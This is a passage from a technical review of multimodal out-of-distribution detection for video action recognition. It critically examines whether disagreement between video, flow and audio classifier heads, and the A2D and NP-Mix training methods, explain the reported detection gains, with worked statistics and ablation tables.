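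Forcing the modalities to have features of equal size does not reliably help either. Planamente and colleagues proposed a training loss that does this, and Dong and colleagues tried it on HMDB51 with video and flow. FPR95 rose from 42.92% to 47.49% for kNN and from 43.36% to 55.55% for Energy. A more direct test of the audio explanation would scale each modality's features separately before joining them, without changing the trained network.

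Whatever the cause, kNN's failure depends on the network. After A2D and NP-Mix training, kNN reached 65.52% on the same video and audio data. With transformer encoders and ordinary training, it reached 52.03%, though Energy also reached only 56.44%.

### Easier unknowns and missing inputs

Doorenbos and colleagues varied the modalities in their Far-OOD test of EPIC-Kitchens against Kinetics-600. They used their own detector, which compares the fused head with the single-modality heads and also uses features and logits.

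| Input | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| Flow | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Audio | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Video and flow | 12.8% | 97.2% |
| Video, flow and audio | 10.8% | 98.0% |

Each added modality helps here. Audio alone has an FPR95 33 points higher than video alone, but adding it to video and flow still lowers their combined FPR95 of 12.8% by 2 points.

The test is fairly easy because the style of filming changes along with the actions, and the soundtracks probably also differ in ways that have little to do with the actions. With all three modalities, the same detector's AUROC was 98.0% here but 65.5% when the unknown clips also came from EPIC-Kitchens. The gains in the table may not carry over to that harder case.

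Another way to measure an input's value is to remove it after training. In the HMDB51 test with A2D and NP-Mix, FPR95 was 36.38% with video and flow. It rose to 47.49% with video alone and to 66.01% with flow alone. Losing the video thus adds almost 30 percentage points, although the MultiOOD paper describes the drop in performance as small.

The jointly trained video head's FPR95 was 16.56 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower than that of a network trained on video alone. The paper calls this a 16.56% relative improvement, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Flow may therefore help partly by shaping what the rest of the network learns during training, although A2D and NP-Mix could also explain the lower FPR95.

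### How much of the gain is ordinary averaging?

Two imperfect scores are often better together simply because their errors partly cancel out. To see how much this could explain, suppose that the video and flow scores are bell-shaped, with the same spread for known and unknown clips. Let d be the gap between the two group averages, in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The energy score's AUROC on HMDB51 was 83.14% for video and 75.51% for flow, which correspond to gaps of 1.36 and 0.98. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the best weighted average has a gap of √(1.36² + 0.98²) ≈ 1.68 and an AUROC of about 88%. The fused network reached 87.46%. Averaging could in principle produce the whole gain, even if disagreement between modalities carried no information.

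Dong and colleagues tried averaging on real scores. They scaled the video and flow scores to between 0 and 1 and computed

α × video score + (1 − α) × flow score

for nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, reporting the best result.

| Scores on HMDB51 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video (Energy) | 64.05% | 83.14% |
| Video (Energy) and flow (Energy), averaged | 49.89% | 85.38% |
| Video (MSP) and flow (Energy), averaged | 46.62% | 86.25% |
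| Fused network (Energy) | 43.36% | 87.46% |

Averaging the two energy scores achieves about two thirds of the fused network's reduction in FPR95 and about half of its gain in AUROC. The averaged score's AUROC is below the calculated 88%, as we would expect if the two scores' errors are correlated. A correlation of about 0.3 would produce the observed AUROC and is plausible for two signals from the same camera.

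The weighted average of MSP for video and Energy for flow has an FPR95 within about 3 points of the fused network's. But it is the best of nine pairings of scores, each with its own weight α. The HMDB51 split has no unknown classes set aside for tuning, so Dong and colleagues apparently chose the weights using the test clips. A developer who had to fix the weight in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

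Averaging does not always help, even with this tuning. For Mahalanobis, combining video and flow raised FPR95 from 51.20% to 52.07%. Averaging Energy on video with Mahalanobis on flow lowered AUROC from 83.14% to 81.96%.

A second score can also help without a second modality. Dong and colleagues combined MSP and Mahalanobis on video alone, again with the best of nine weights, and FPR95 fell to 41.61%. This is lower than the fused network's 43.36% under Energy, although the AUROC is also a point lower. A fairer comparison would give the fused network a detector that also uses both features and class scores, such as ViM, which had an FPR95 of 36.82% with video and flow. In this comparison, flow still seems to help, but by about 5 points instead of 21.

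Averaging energy scores ignores which class has the highest logit in each modality. Suppose there are three classes, and a video head gives "draw sword" a logit of 4 and the others 0. Its energy score is log(e⁴ + 2) = 4.04. If a flow head gives 4 to either "draw sword" or "dribble" and 0 to the other classes, its score is also 4.04, so the average is the same whether the two heads agree or disagree.

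A fused head's energy score can depend on whether the modalities agree. If the head adds the two sets of logits, the score is 8.00 when both modalities favour "draw sword" and 4.70 when one favours "dribble". Disagreement could therefore lower the fused score on unknown clips and help the detector, even if nobody measures disagreement directly.

On HMDB51, adding flow reduced FPR95 by 21 points, about 14 of which were available without comparing the classes predicted from video and flow. Disagreement may explain part of the other 7, but so may joint training or the fused head's access to all the features. Extra modalities often improve detection, but these comparisons do not show that disagreement is the reason. A useful control would be to combine two video networks trained from different random initialisations. If they gave a similar gain, the benefit would come from having a second network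 rather than a second kind of signal.

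## Why modalities might disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and how much they do

Training teaches every head to predict the same label for a known action, even though the video head may identify "draw sword" by the blade and the flow head by the swing of the arm. The loss does not train the heads to agree on actions outside the training classes. Dong and colleagues argue that the prediction from each modality then depends on that modality's own characteristics, and that these predictions differ.

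This is why the heads can disagree on an unknown action, but whether they do depends on the clip. If the frames and the motion both resemble "draw sword", both heads may predict it even though nothing in training required them to.

### Earlier work on comparing classifiers

The idea that agreement between two views is informative comes from research on learning with few labels. In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, two classifiers see different parts of each example and help to label data for each other. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that agreement on unlabelled examples can limit how often such classifiers are wrong. The proof assumes that the two parts are statistically independent within each class. If y is the true class and h₁ and h₂ are the two predictions, then

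I(h₁; h₂) ≤ I(h₁; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Two classifiers that agree often must both be tracking the class, because they have nothing else in common.

Suppose that, in a very large sample, h₁ disagrees with h₂ in 5% of the cases where h₂ chooses a certain class. The bound divides this 5% by the difference between the agreement and disagreement rates, 95% − 5% = 90%, so h₁ mislabels at most 5.6% of the examples in that class. The two classifiers could still have swapped the names of some classes, but a few labelled examples would reveal this.

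The disagreement hypothesis reverses this reasoning by proposing that if an input has no correct class, nothing leads the heads to predict the same one. The theorem does not prove this, because it assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Dasgupta and colleagues also say that independence is at best approximately true in practice. It is clearly false for video and flow, since software computes the flow from the same frames.

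Researchers had used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images before MultiOOD. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (Yu and Aizawa, 2019) trained two heads on the same image features, starting from different random weights. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the heads disagreed more on most images from two other datasets than on CIFAR-10 images, so this effect does not require different modalities.

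Yu and Aizawa then trained the heads to diverge on a mixture of unlabelled known and unknown images, normally taken from the test data. With CIFAR-100 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, this reached an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 71.6% for maximum softmax probability. The training makes one head confident and the other undecided on unknown images, so the heads can diverge without favouring different classes.

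In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) tested the same method on harder splits, with half the classes of a dataset known and half unknown. They compared it with their own method and with an ordinary ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

| Dataset, split in half | Yu and Aizawa's method | Ordinary ensemble | Țifrea and colleagues' method |
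|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 69% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| House numbers | 91% | 92% | 95% |

The figures are AUROC. Yu and Aizawa's method did worst on all three splits, even though it was tuned using unknown test images. Țifrea and colleagues explain that heads miss unknown inputs if they disagree too little and also flag familiar ones if they disagree too much. To get disagreement only on unknown images, they fine-tune several copies of a classifier. Each copy learns a different arbitrary label for all the unlabelled images, and training stops before the copies learn these wrong labels for the familiar images among them.

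Both methods need unlabelled examples of the unknown classes. An older ensemble method, Agree to Disagree, also needs them because it trains its members to disagree on a separate set of OOD examples (*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, 2024). Dong and colleagues' A2D loss has the same name but doesn't need real OOD examples.

### Measuring the distance between two predictions

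Dong and colleagues measure disagreement with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

‖p − q‖₁ = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Half the distance is the share of probability that must move between classes to make the predictions match. The following invented predictions give the probabilities of "draw sword", "dribble" and "pour", in that order.

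| Clip | Video head | Flow head | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Known action, both heads correct | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Unknown action, heads split | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Unknown action, same wrong class | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Unknown action, both heads unsure | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Known action, flow head unsure | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.20 |

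In the second row, the differences of 0.70, 0.70 and 0 add up to 1.40. This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts for unknown actions. In the third row, the heads agree on a wrong answer, so the unknown clip has a smaller distance than the known clip in the first row. The last row has a large distance even though both heads rank the correct class first, because the L1 distance also reflects differences in confidence.

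### The measurement on HMDB51

On HMDB51, with 25 known classes, Dong and colleagues found that the video and flow predictions differed much more on OOD clips than on ID clips, as expected. The average L1 distance between them was 1.42 for OOD clips and 0.63 for ID clips.

The discrepancy of 0.63 on ID data is almost a third of the maximum, though Dong and colleagues call it negligible. Making the two predictions match on an average familiar clip would require moving about 32% of the probability to other classes.

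The OOD average of 1.42 is also lower than independent guessing would produce. If each head chose one of the 25 classes at random with complete confidence, they would choose the same class 4% of the time, and the average distance would be 1.92. The heads must therefore often make the same guess on unknown clips, or often be unsure.

### Why a gap between averages is not enough

A detector classifies clips one at a time, so its performance depends on how much the distances vary around the two averages. Dong and colleagues report the averages but not this variation.

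Suppose the distances follow normal distributions with these averages and a standard deviation of 0.3. The detector treats clips with a small distance as familiar. To accept 95% of ID clips, it needs a threshold of 0.63 + 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 1.12. This is about one standard deviation below the OOD average, so it wrongly accepts about 16% of OOD clips. If the standard deviation is 0.6 instead, the threshold rises to 1.62, which is above the OOD average, and FPR95 rises to about 63%.

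| Assumed spread around averages of 0.63 and 1.42 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 16% | 97% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.44 | 44% | 90% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.6 | 63% | 82% |
| Every distance is either 0 or 2 | 100% | 70% |

The energy score had an FPR95 of 43.36% on this split, so disagreement would roughly match it with a standard deviation of 0.44.

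The normal curves are only a rough guide, since real distances always lie between 0 and 2. The last row shows the opposite extreme, in which both heads are always completely confident. Given the measured averages, they would then choose different classes for 31.5% of ID clips and 71% of OOD clips. To accept 95% of the ID clips, the detector would have to accept some with a distance of 2, and therefore every OOD clip.

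Yu and Aizawa's results show that similar gaps can come with different error rates. They varied the unlabelled training images while keeping CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD. They measured discrepancy as the difference between the two heads' entropies, where entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. The average discrepancy was 2.35 higher for OOD images than for ID images in one version and 2.32 higher in another. Yet the lowest achievable average of the false-alarm and miss rates was 0.7% in the first version and 3.8% in the second.

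### A correlation across four datasets

Dong and colleagues also report what they call a strong correlation between better detection and a larger gap between the OOD and ID distances. The correlation is based on four Near-OOD datasets, each measured before and after training with A2D. If two quantities were unrelated, ranking four datasets by each would still give the same order by chance one time in 24.

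Other properties of the datasets could explain the pattern. Accuracy on the known classes, for example, tracks detection performance almost perfectly when the network trains without A2D:

| Near-OOD dataset | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC with the energy score |
|---|---:|---:|
| UCF101 50/51 | 99.22% | 96.06% |
| HMDB51 25/26 | 89.32% | 87.46% |
| Kinetics-600 129/100 | 80.11% | 75.49% |
| EPIC-Kitchens 4/4 | 71.46% | 68.29% |

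The correlation between these two columns is 0.996. Heads that classify known actions well will usually agree on them, which lowers the ID distance and tends to widen the gap. The gap could therefore be a by-product of how easy the known classes are to recognise.

Comparing each dataset before and after A2D avoids this problem, because the classes stay the same. A2D widened the gap and improved detection on all four datasets. But it also changes the encoders and the fused head, so the wider gap may not have caused the improvement.

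All these comparisons used the energy of the fused head as the detection score, not the distance. When Doorenbos and colleagues used the distance as the score, it was a weak indicator of unfamiliar inputs.

### When unknown actions produce agreement

Heads can agree on an unknown action because it resembles the same known action in every modality. Swinging a sword may look like drawing one, and the arm may also move in a similar way. Suppose the video and flow heads each label 80% of the clips in an unknown class "draw sword". Even if their errors are independent within that class, both will predict "draw sword" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the clips.

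If this is the main problem, detection by disagreement should work much better for some unknown classes than for others, and worst for those that closely resemble a known class. Adding audio should help only when the unknown action sounds different from the known one it resembles.

Heads can also have a small distance because neither is confident. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images. They trained five networks with different random seeds on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD datasets. They measured disagreement as

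entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

This score had an average FPR95 of 78.84%, compared with 62.12% for the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, the figures were 90.05% and 59.22%.

Xia and Bouganis explain that networks cannot disagree strongly when each is unsure. With K classes, a prediction's entropy cannot exceed log K. If the individual predictions are close to that limit, their average cannot have much more entropy than they do, so the disagreement score stays near zero. The unfamiliar images did make the networks less certain, which is why the entropy of a single network worked better.

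Disagreement worked best on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a trained network was confident about them. If video and flow heads behave the same way, disagreement should be most useful for unknown clips on which each head is confident, and add little where ordinary confidence scores already work. But the ensemble members all received the same image, so heads that receive different signals may disagree more.

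### When known actions produce disagreement

One modality may be worse at recognising the known actions. If the video head labels 90% of known clips correctly and the flow head 60%, then the video head is right and the flow head wrong on at least 30% of these clips, so they predict different classes for them. A threshold that accepts 95% of known clips would then accept many clips on which the heads disagree, including unknown ones.

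If this objection is right, false alarms should be concentrated on known clips that the weaker head gets wrong, and improving that head should reduce them. Adding a weak modality could also make a disagreement score worse even when it improves the fused classifier.

Some disagreement would remain even if every head were as good as its signal allows. In *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023) divide the information two modalities provide about a label into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either modality, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two together. They prove that if the best possible single-modality classifiers disagree substantially, the disagreement must come from unique or synergistic information. They also warn that poorly trained classifiers can disagree for reasons that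 reveal nothing about the data.

The paper's examples come from ordinary labelled data, so the disagreement has nothing to do with unknown classes. On MIMIC, a set of hospital records, disagreement between patient tables and sensor readings was 0.13 on the paper's scale, mainly because the tables contained unique information. On MUStARD, a set of videos labelled for sarcasm, it was 0.12, largely because of synergy, since sarcasm often depends on a contradiction between the words and how someone says them.

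One of Liang and colleagues' artificial datasets shows how large the distance can be. It has two signals, x₁ and x₂, and a label, each either 0 or 1. When both signals are 0, the label is always 1, but the best classifier that sees only x₁ gives label 1 a probability of 92%, while the best one that sees only x₂ gives it 13%. The L1 distance between these predictions is about 1.57, higher than the average for unknown clips on HMDB51. The two classifiers choose different labels for about 12% of the inputs in this dataset, all of which are familiar.

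Synergy does not always cause disagreement. If the label is 1 exactly when the two signals differ, and all four combinations are equally common, neither signal alone helps predict the label. Both heads then give each label a probability of 50%, so the distance between their predictions is 0.

Disagreement should work best as a signal of unknown actions when each modality is enough to recognise the known actions but the modalities lead to different predictions for unknown ones. If recognising known actions requires both modalities, the single-modality heads will still disagree on clips of those actions even with better training. The fused head should be confident and correct on many of these clips, and a detector based on disagreement would wrongly reject them.

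## Training models to disagree: A2D and NP-Mix

Yu and Aizawa needed unlabelled examples of the unknown classes to train their two heads to disagree. Dong and colleagues tried to get a similar effect using only known clips. Their training loss, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), rewards the single-modality heads for agreeing on the correct class of a training clip and differing on all the others. They expected this to make the heads differ more on unknown clips too. A second method, NP-Mix, blends the features of known clips into artificial unknown ones and trains the heads to disagree on those as well.

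### The A2D loss, step by step

Take a training clip whose correct class is c, and let p and q be the class probabilities from the video head and the flow head. A2D first deletes the probability of class c from both. With C known classes, this leaves two lists of C − 1 numbers, p̄ and q̄. The loss then uses the Hellinger distance between them:

D(p̄, q̄) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√p̄ᵢ − √q̄ᵢ)² )

Training minimises a loss, so the distance enters with a minus sign. The rest of the loss is the cross-entropy of the fused head and the two single-modality heads, averaged:

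L = ⅓ (CE_fused + CE_video + CE_flow) − γ D(p̄, q̄)

The weight γ sets how much the disagreement counts. With video, flow and audio, D is the average over the three pairs of heads.

In the following invented predictions, the correct class is "draw sword" and the other two are "dribble" and "pour". The last column shows the distance after the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Video head | Flow head | Distance | Distance after rescaling |
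|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 0, 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

In the first row, the heads agree on "draw sword" but put the other 0.30 on different classes, so the distance is √(½ × (0.30 + 0.30)) = 0.55. In the second row, they spread the other 0.30 identically, so the distance is 0. A2D therefore favours the first row.

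The heads could satisfy this loss without learning much about the clip. The video head might always put the probability it doesn't give the correct class on classes in the first half of the list, and the flow head on classes in the second half. This could still help with unknown clips, because when a clip gives only weak evidence for any known class, these fixed preferences would determine the predictions and the heads would disagree. But if an unknown sword clip looks like "draw sword" to both heads, A2D doesn't discourage them from agreeing, because the loss rewards agreement on "draw sword" whenever it is the correct class.

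### A conflict with cross-entropy

Without rescaling, the distance has a ceiling. If the two heads leave r₁ and r₂ of their probability off the correct class, then

D ≤ √((r₁ + r₂)/2).

If both heads assign all their probability to the correct class, their predictions cannot differ. Cross-entropy pushes r₁ and r₂ towards 0, while the distance term rewards keeping them above 0.

The formula shows where the two would balance. Suppose both heads give the correct class the same probability t and put the rest on different classes, so that D = √(1 − t). Their part of the loss is then

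−⅔ ln t − γ √(1 − t).

With γ = 0.5, the value given in the MultiOOD paper, this is 0 at t = 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.088 when t is about 0.89. A single-modality head that minimises it would therefore give 11% of its probability to the wrong classes, even on a clip it recognises perfectly. That share would be 29% with γ = 1 and less than 1% with γ = 0.1. The top-ranked class would stay the same, and the fused head has no distance term, so the loss doesn't directly lower its confidence.

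Rescaling would remove most of this conflict, because the distance would then depend only on how each head divides the leftover probability, not on how much is left or on the logit of the correct class. The paper's equations omit this step, although the paper describes the shortened lists as probabilities and the Hellinger distance normally compares lists that add up to 1. The training commands that Dong and colleagues released with their code set the distance and its weight but have no option for rescaling, so they don't show which version produced the results.

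Li, Gong and colleagues (2024) object in *DPU* that pushing the heads apart equally on every clip can reduce accuracy on the known classes. In the main MultiOOD results, A2D had little effect on the fused head's accuracy, which rose from 89.32% to 90.63% on HMDB51, fell from 80.11% to 79.50% on Kinetics-600, and stayed at 71.46% on EPIC-Kitchens. The MultiOOD paper doesn't report accuracies for these networks' single-modality heads, where the formula predicts the largest effect.

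### Making artificial unknown clips with NP-Mix

NP-Mix stands for Nearest Neighbor Prototype-based Mixup. It works on features, so it produces no actual video. The steps are:

1. Join the video and flow features of each training clip into one list, Z.
2. Average these lists within each class to get a prototype, a kind of typical clip.
3. For a class c, find the N classes with the closest prototypes and pick one of them, s, at random. The paper uses N = 2.
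4. Draw one clip from c and one from s, and mix their features: Z̃ = λZ₁ + (1 − λ)Z₂.
5. Split Z̃ back into a video part and a flow part, and pass each to its own head.

The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 10. About 95% of its values lie between 0.29 and 0.71, so most mixtures fall well between the two clips.

Mixing each class only with its nearest neighbours makes the mixed point less likely to land on a third class. If three prototypes lie on a line at 0, 4 and 9, the midpoint of the outer two is 4.5, close to the middle class, while the midpoint of the first two is 2, in the gap between them. This restriction hardly matters on EPIC-Kitchens, which has only four known classes, so the two nearest neighbours are two of the three possible partners.

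Two further terms apply to the mixtures. One rewards a large Hellinger distance between the heads, this time over all classes, since a mixture has no correct class to exclude. The other rewards high entropy, so that neither head is confident. Entropy is highest when a head gives every class the same probability, but two heads that both do this make identical predictions. The heads can largely satisfy both terms by dividing the classes between them. With four classes, suppose the video head gives 50% to each of the first two and the flow head gives 50% to each of the last two. The distance is then 1 and the entropy of each head is 0.69. If both heads are uniform, the distance is 0 and the entropy of each is 1.39. With equal weights, dividing the classes scores higher, with a total of 1.69 compared with 1.39.

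The video and flow parts of a mixture contain the same two classes in the same proportions. If λ is 0.6, each part is 60% "draw sword" and 40% "dribble". NP-Mix therefore trains the heads to disagree on ambiguous evidence, but it includes no examples in which the evidence from the two modalities conflicts, such as a clip whose setting suggests one action and whose movement suggests another.

### Results on new classes from the same dataset

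The table gives FPR95 and AUROC for the energy score with video and flow.

| Near-OOD dataset | Ordinary training | A2D | A2D and NP-Mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HMDB51 25/26 | 43.36 / 87.46 | 39.22 / 88.84 | 36.38 / 88.91 |
| UCF101 50/51 | 22.52 / 96.06 | 9.81 / 98.16 | 6.50 / 98.48 |
| EPIC-Kitchens 4/4 | 76.68 / 68.29 | 66.98 / 72.45 | 67.91 / 73.79 |
| Kinetics-600 129/100 | 68.75 / 75.49 | 64.59 / 76.45 | 63.69 / 77.11 |

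A2D lowers FPR95 on all four datasets, but by very different amounts. With both methods, the share of unknown clips wrongly accepted falls by 71% on UCF101 and by 7% on Kinetics-600. Ordinary training already did best on UCF101, and pretraining covered many of its "unknown" classes. Perhaps the new losses mainly preserve distinctions that the pretrained encoders could make, though no MultiOOD experiment tests this.

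A2D also helps with scores other than Energy. Dong and colleagues tested ten methods on each dataset, and A2D lowered FPR95 in 39 of the 40 combinations. The exception was Mahalanobis on HMDB51, where FPR95 rose from 40.31% to 44.88%. NP-Mix helped less consistently. Adding it to A2D lowered FPR95 in 27 of the 40 combinations, raised it in 12 and left one unchanged. On UCF101, for example, A2D lowered kNN's FPR95 from 15.63% to 7.48%, but adding NP-Mix raised it to 12.04%. On EPIC-Kitchens with Energy, the results for A2D with and without NP-Mix differ by about five clips.

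These are single runs, although repeats on HMDB51 with other seeds and other class splits also favoured the new training. The commands released by Dong and colleagues show that the last two columns differ in A2D's weight as well as in the use of NP-Mix. The weight is 1.0 when A2D is used alone, but with NP-Mix it is 0.5 on HMDB51 and UCF101 and 0.1 on EPIC-Kitchens and Kinetics-600. The paper mentions only γ = 0.5. On EPIC-Kitchens, the A2D command also sets 50 passes through the training data, compared with 20 for the ordinary network. Longer training cannot explain the whole gain there, because A2D with NP-Mix did about as well after 20 passes.

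Choosing a different detector can matter as much as the training. On HMDB51, ViM had an FPR95 of 36.82% on the ordinary network, almost the same as the 36.38% that Energy reached after training with A2D and NP-Mix.

If disagreement between independent signals were the main benefit, audio should profit at least as much as flow. Under Energy, it profits less:

| Input | EPIC-Kitchens, before and after | Kinetics-600, before and after |
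|---|---:|---:|
| Video, flow | 76.68 → 67.91 | 68.75 → 63.69 |
| Video, audio | 69.59 → 67.72 | 65.69 → 64.12 |
| Audio, flow | 73.88 → 70.90 | 77.76 → 76.11 |

The figures are FPR95, before and after training with both methods. Video with audio starts ahead of video with flow, but the training mostly removes its lead. Its AUROC on EPIC-Kitchens falls slightly, from 73.58% to 72.66%. Detectors that had failed on audio features improve far more. With video and audio on EPIC-Kitchens, kNN's FPR95 drops from 97.20% to 79.66%, which is still poor.

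The gains also appear with other encoders. With an I3D network for video and a TSN network for flow, Energy improved from 50.76% to 36.60% on HMDB51. With transformer encoders for video and audio on EPIC-Kitchens, it improved from 83.40% to 69.78%. The EPIC-Kitchens experiment also shows why detection scores should be reported with accuracy on the known classes. ASH improved from 94.96% to 89.74%, but the network with ASH then labelled only 14.93% of the known clips correctly, down from 52.61% and below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four classes.

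### Results on other datasets

The Far-OOD experiments compare ordinary training with training that uses both A2D and NP-Mix, so they cannot show what each method contributes on its own. The next table gives the average FPR95 over four unknown datasets.

| Detector | HMDB51 as ID | Kinetics-600 as ID |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 35.75 → 27.74 | 58.42 → 58.83 |
| GEN | 33.55 → 23.24 | 54.90 → 50.19 |
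| Energy | 29.73 → 22.72 | 61.98 → 55.31 |
| kNN | 23.18 → 16.76 | 59.63 → 55.83 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.84 → 14.34 | 89.97 → 88.09 |
| ViM | 16.73 → 11.77 | 61.40 → 54.46 |
| ASH | 42.02 → 24.03 | 55.80 → 52.09 |

With HMDB51 as the known dataset, all ten methods improved on all four unknown datasets. The largest reduction was 23 points, for ASH on Kinetics-600 clips. AUROC fell in a few cases where it was already about 98%, but by less than a quarter of a point.

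With Kinetics-600 as the known dataset, FPR95 improved in 34 of 40 combinations and worsened in six. In three of those six, the unknown data was EPIC-Kitchens, and FPR95 rose by 9.47 points with MSP (from 43.37% to 52.84%), 3.28 with GEN and 1.71 with ASH. On the same kitchen clips and with the same two networks, FPR95 fell by 9.59 points with Energy. The training therefore made these clips easier or harder to detect depending on the scoring formula. This may be because it reduced the overall size of the logits on kitchen clips, which lowers the energy-based score, while one class still stood out from the rest, which keeps the softmax probability high.

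On average, this training did not improve detection with MSP on Kinetics-600. It may also have made the network more sensitive to unfamiliar filming conditions, which would improve the Far-OOD scores.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Dong and colleagues replaced the Hellinger distance with three others on HMDB51, keeping NP-Mix. All the alternatives improved on ordinary training (FPR95):

| Detector | Ordinary training | L1 | L2 | Wasserstein | Hellinger |
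|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy | 43.36 | 37.04 | 37.69 | 36.17 | 36.38 |
| GEN | 43.79 | 39.87 | 42.27 | 37.91 | 35.95 |
| kNN | 42.92 | 35.73 | 35.51 | 36.60 | 33.77 |
| ViM | 36.82 | 32.24 | 33.99 | 33.99 | 34.64 |

Of the four distances, Hellinger works best with GEN and kNN, Wasserstein with Energy, and L1 with ViM, where Hellinger does worst. Hellinger's square roots make it more sensitive to small probabilities, so it can keep pushing the heads apart when both give the correct class a probability near 1. In the last row of the first table, where the incorrect classes share a probability of 0.02, Hellinger reaches 14% of its maximum, while L1 would reach only 2%. The results for Energy and ViM suggest that this sensitivity is not essential.

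The choice of artificial outliers makes more difference. VOS and NPOS are earlier methods that place outliers close to the known data, and Mixup blends clips from any two classes. In the MultiOOD paper, each is combined with A2D and compared with ordinary training, and the paper concludes that all of them improve detection. A2D alone is a more informative comparison, and its results are available from the main experiments on the same split:

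| Detector | Ordinary training | A2D alone | with VOS | with NPOS | with Mixup | with NP-Mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy | 43.36 | 39.22 | 37.69 | 43.14 | 42.27 | 36.38 |
| GEN | 43.79 | 38.56 | 37.69 | 44.44 | 42.70 | 35.95 |
| kNN | 42.92 | 33.33 | 38.34 | 40.52 | 36.17 | 33.77 |
| ViM | 36.82 | 33.77 | 35.51 | 37.69 | 37.04 | 34.64 |

NPOS and Mixup gave a higher FPR95 than A2D alone with all four detectors, and with GEN and ViM, NPOS was also worse than ordinary training. VOS and NP-Mix lowered FPR95 with Energy and GEN, which use only the classifier's output, but raised it with kNN and ViM, which use features. NP-Mix was the best of the four outlier methods with every detector. The lower A2D weight in the released NP-Mix command may partly explain why it did worse than A2D alone with kNN and ViM.

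NP-Mix's settings seem to matter little. Values of N from 1 to 4 and Beta parameters of 2, 4 and 10 all improved on ordinary training. In *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, Liu et al. later proposed a much faster way to make outliers, which they also tested on MultiOOD.

### Disagreement may not be the cause of the improvement

After training with A2D, Dong and colleagues detect unknown clips with the same standard formulas as before, which ignore the single-modality heads. The loss has no disagreement term for the fused head, which is trained only with cross-entropy on known clips and never on NP-Mix's mixtures. Any effect of A2D on the fused score must therefore come through the encoders, whose features all the heads share. The large improvement of kNN on HMDB51, from 42.92% to 33.33%, is consistent with this, because kNN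 uses only features. The question is then which part of the loss makes the features more useful.

One candidate explanation is the added heads themselves. The commands released by Dong and colleagues switch on the single-modality predictions for the A2D runs but not for the ordinary ones. If the published results follow these commands, the A2D network has the distance term, and each of its encoders also has to recognise the action without help from the other. The second change alone could improve features, since an encoder in an ordinary network can contribute little if the other one already gives the right answer. Training with the extra heads and γ = 0 would separate the two effects, but the MultiOOD paper's results don't include this comparison.

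NP-Mix's entropy term raises a similar problem. Training heads to make uncertain predictions on blended features is a familiar idea that needs only one modality. The paper never tests either the entropy term or the disagreement on mixtures without the other.

Another ablation replaced A2D and NP-Mix with other training tasks that link the modalities. The table again shows FPR95 on HMDB51 and includes A2D alone for comparison.

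| Extra training task | Energy | GEN | kNN | ViM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.36 | 43.79 | 42.92 | 36.82 |
| Contrastive loss | 39.65 | 41.61 | 37.69 | 36.38 |
| Cross-modal distillation | 53.81 | 55.34 | 43.79 | 39.87 |
| Cross-modal translation | 44.44 | 48.58 | 39.43 | 39.43 |
| A2D | 39.22 | 38.56 | 33.33 | 33.77 |

Distillation, which trains one modality's network to imitate another's, made detection much worse. We would expect this if differences between modalities help detection. Translation, which predicts one modality's features from another's, had mixed effects.

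The contrastive loss is harder to reconcile with that view. Dong and colleagues list it among multimodal tasks and cite supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels, but they don't describe how they form the pairs. If the pairs include video and flow features, the loss pulls the two modalities together whenever they show the same action, which is roughly the opposite of what A2D encourages. Yet it did almost as well as A2D with the Energy detector, with an FPR95 of 39.65% compared with 39.22%. The percentages fit a test with 459 unknown clips, so this difference is two clips. A2D leads by 3 to 4 points with the other three detectors.

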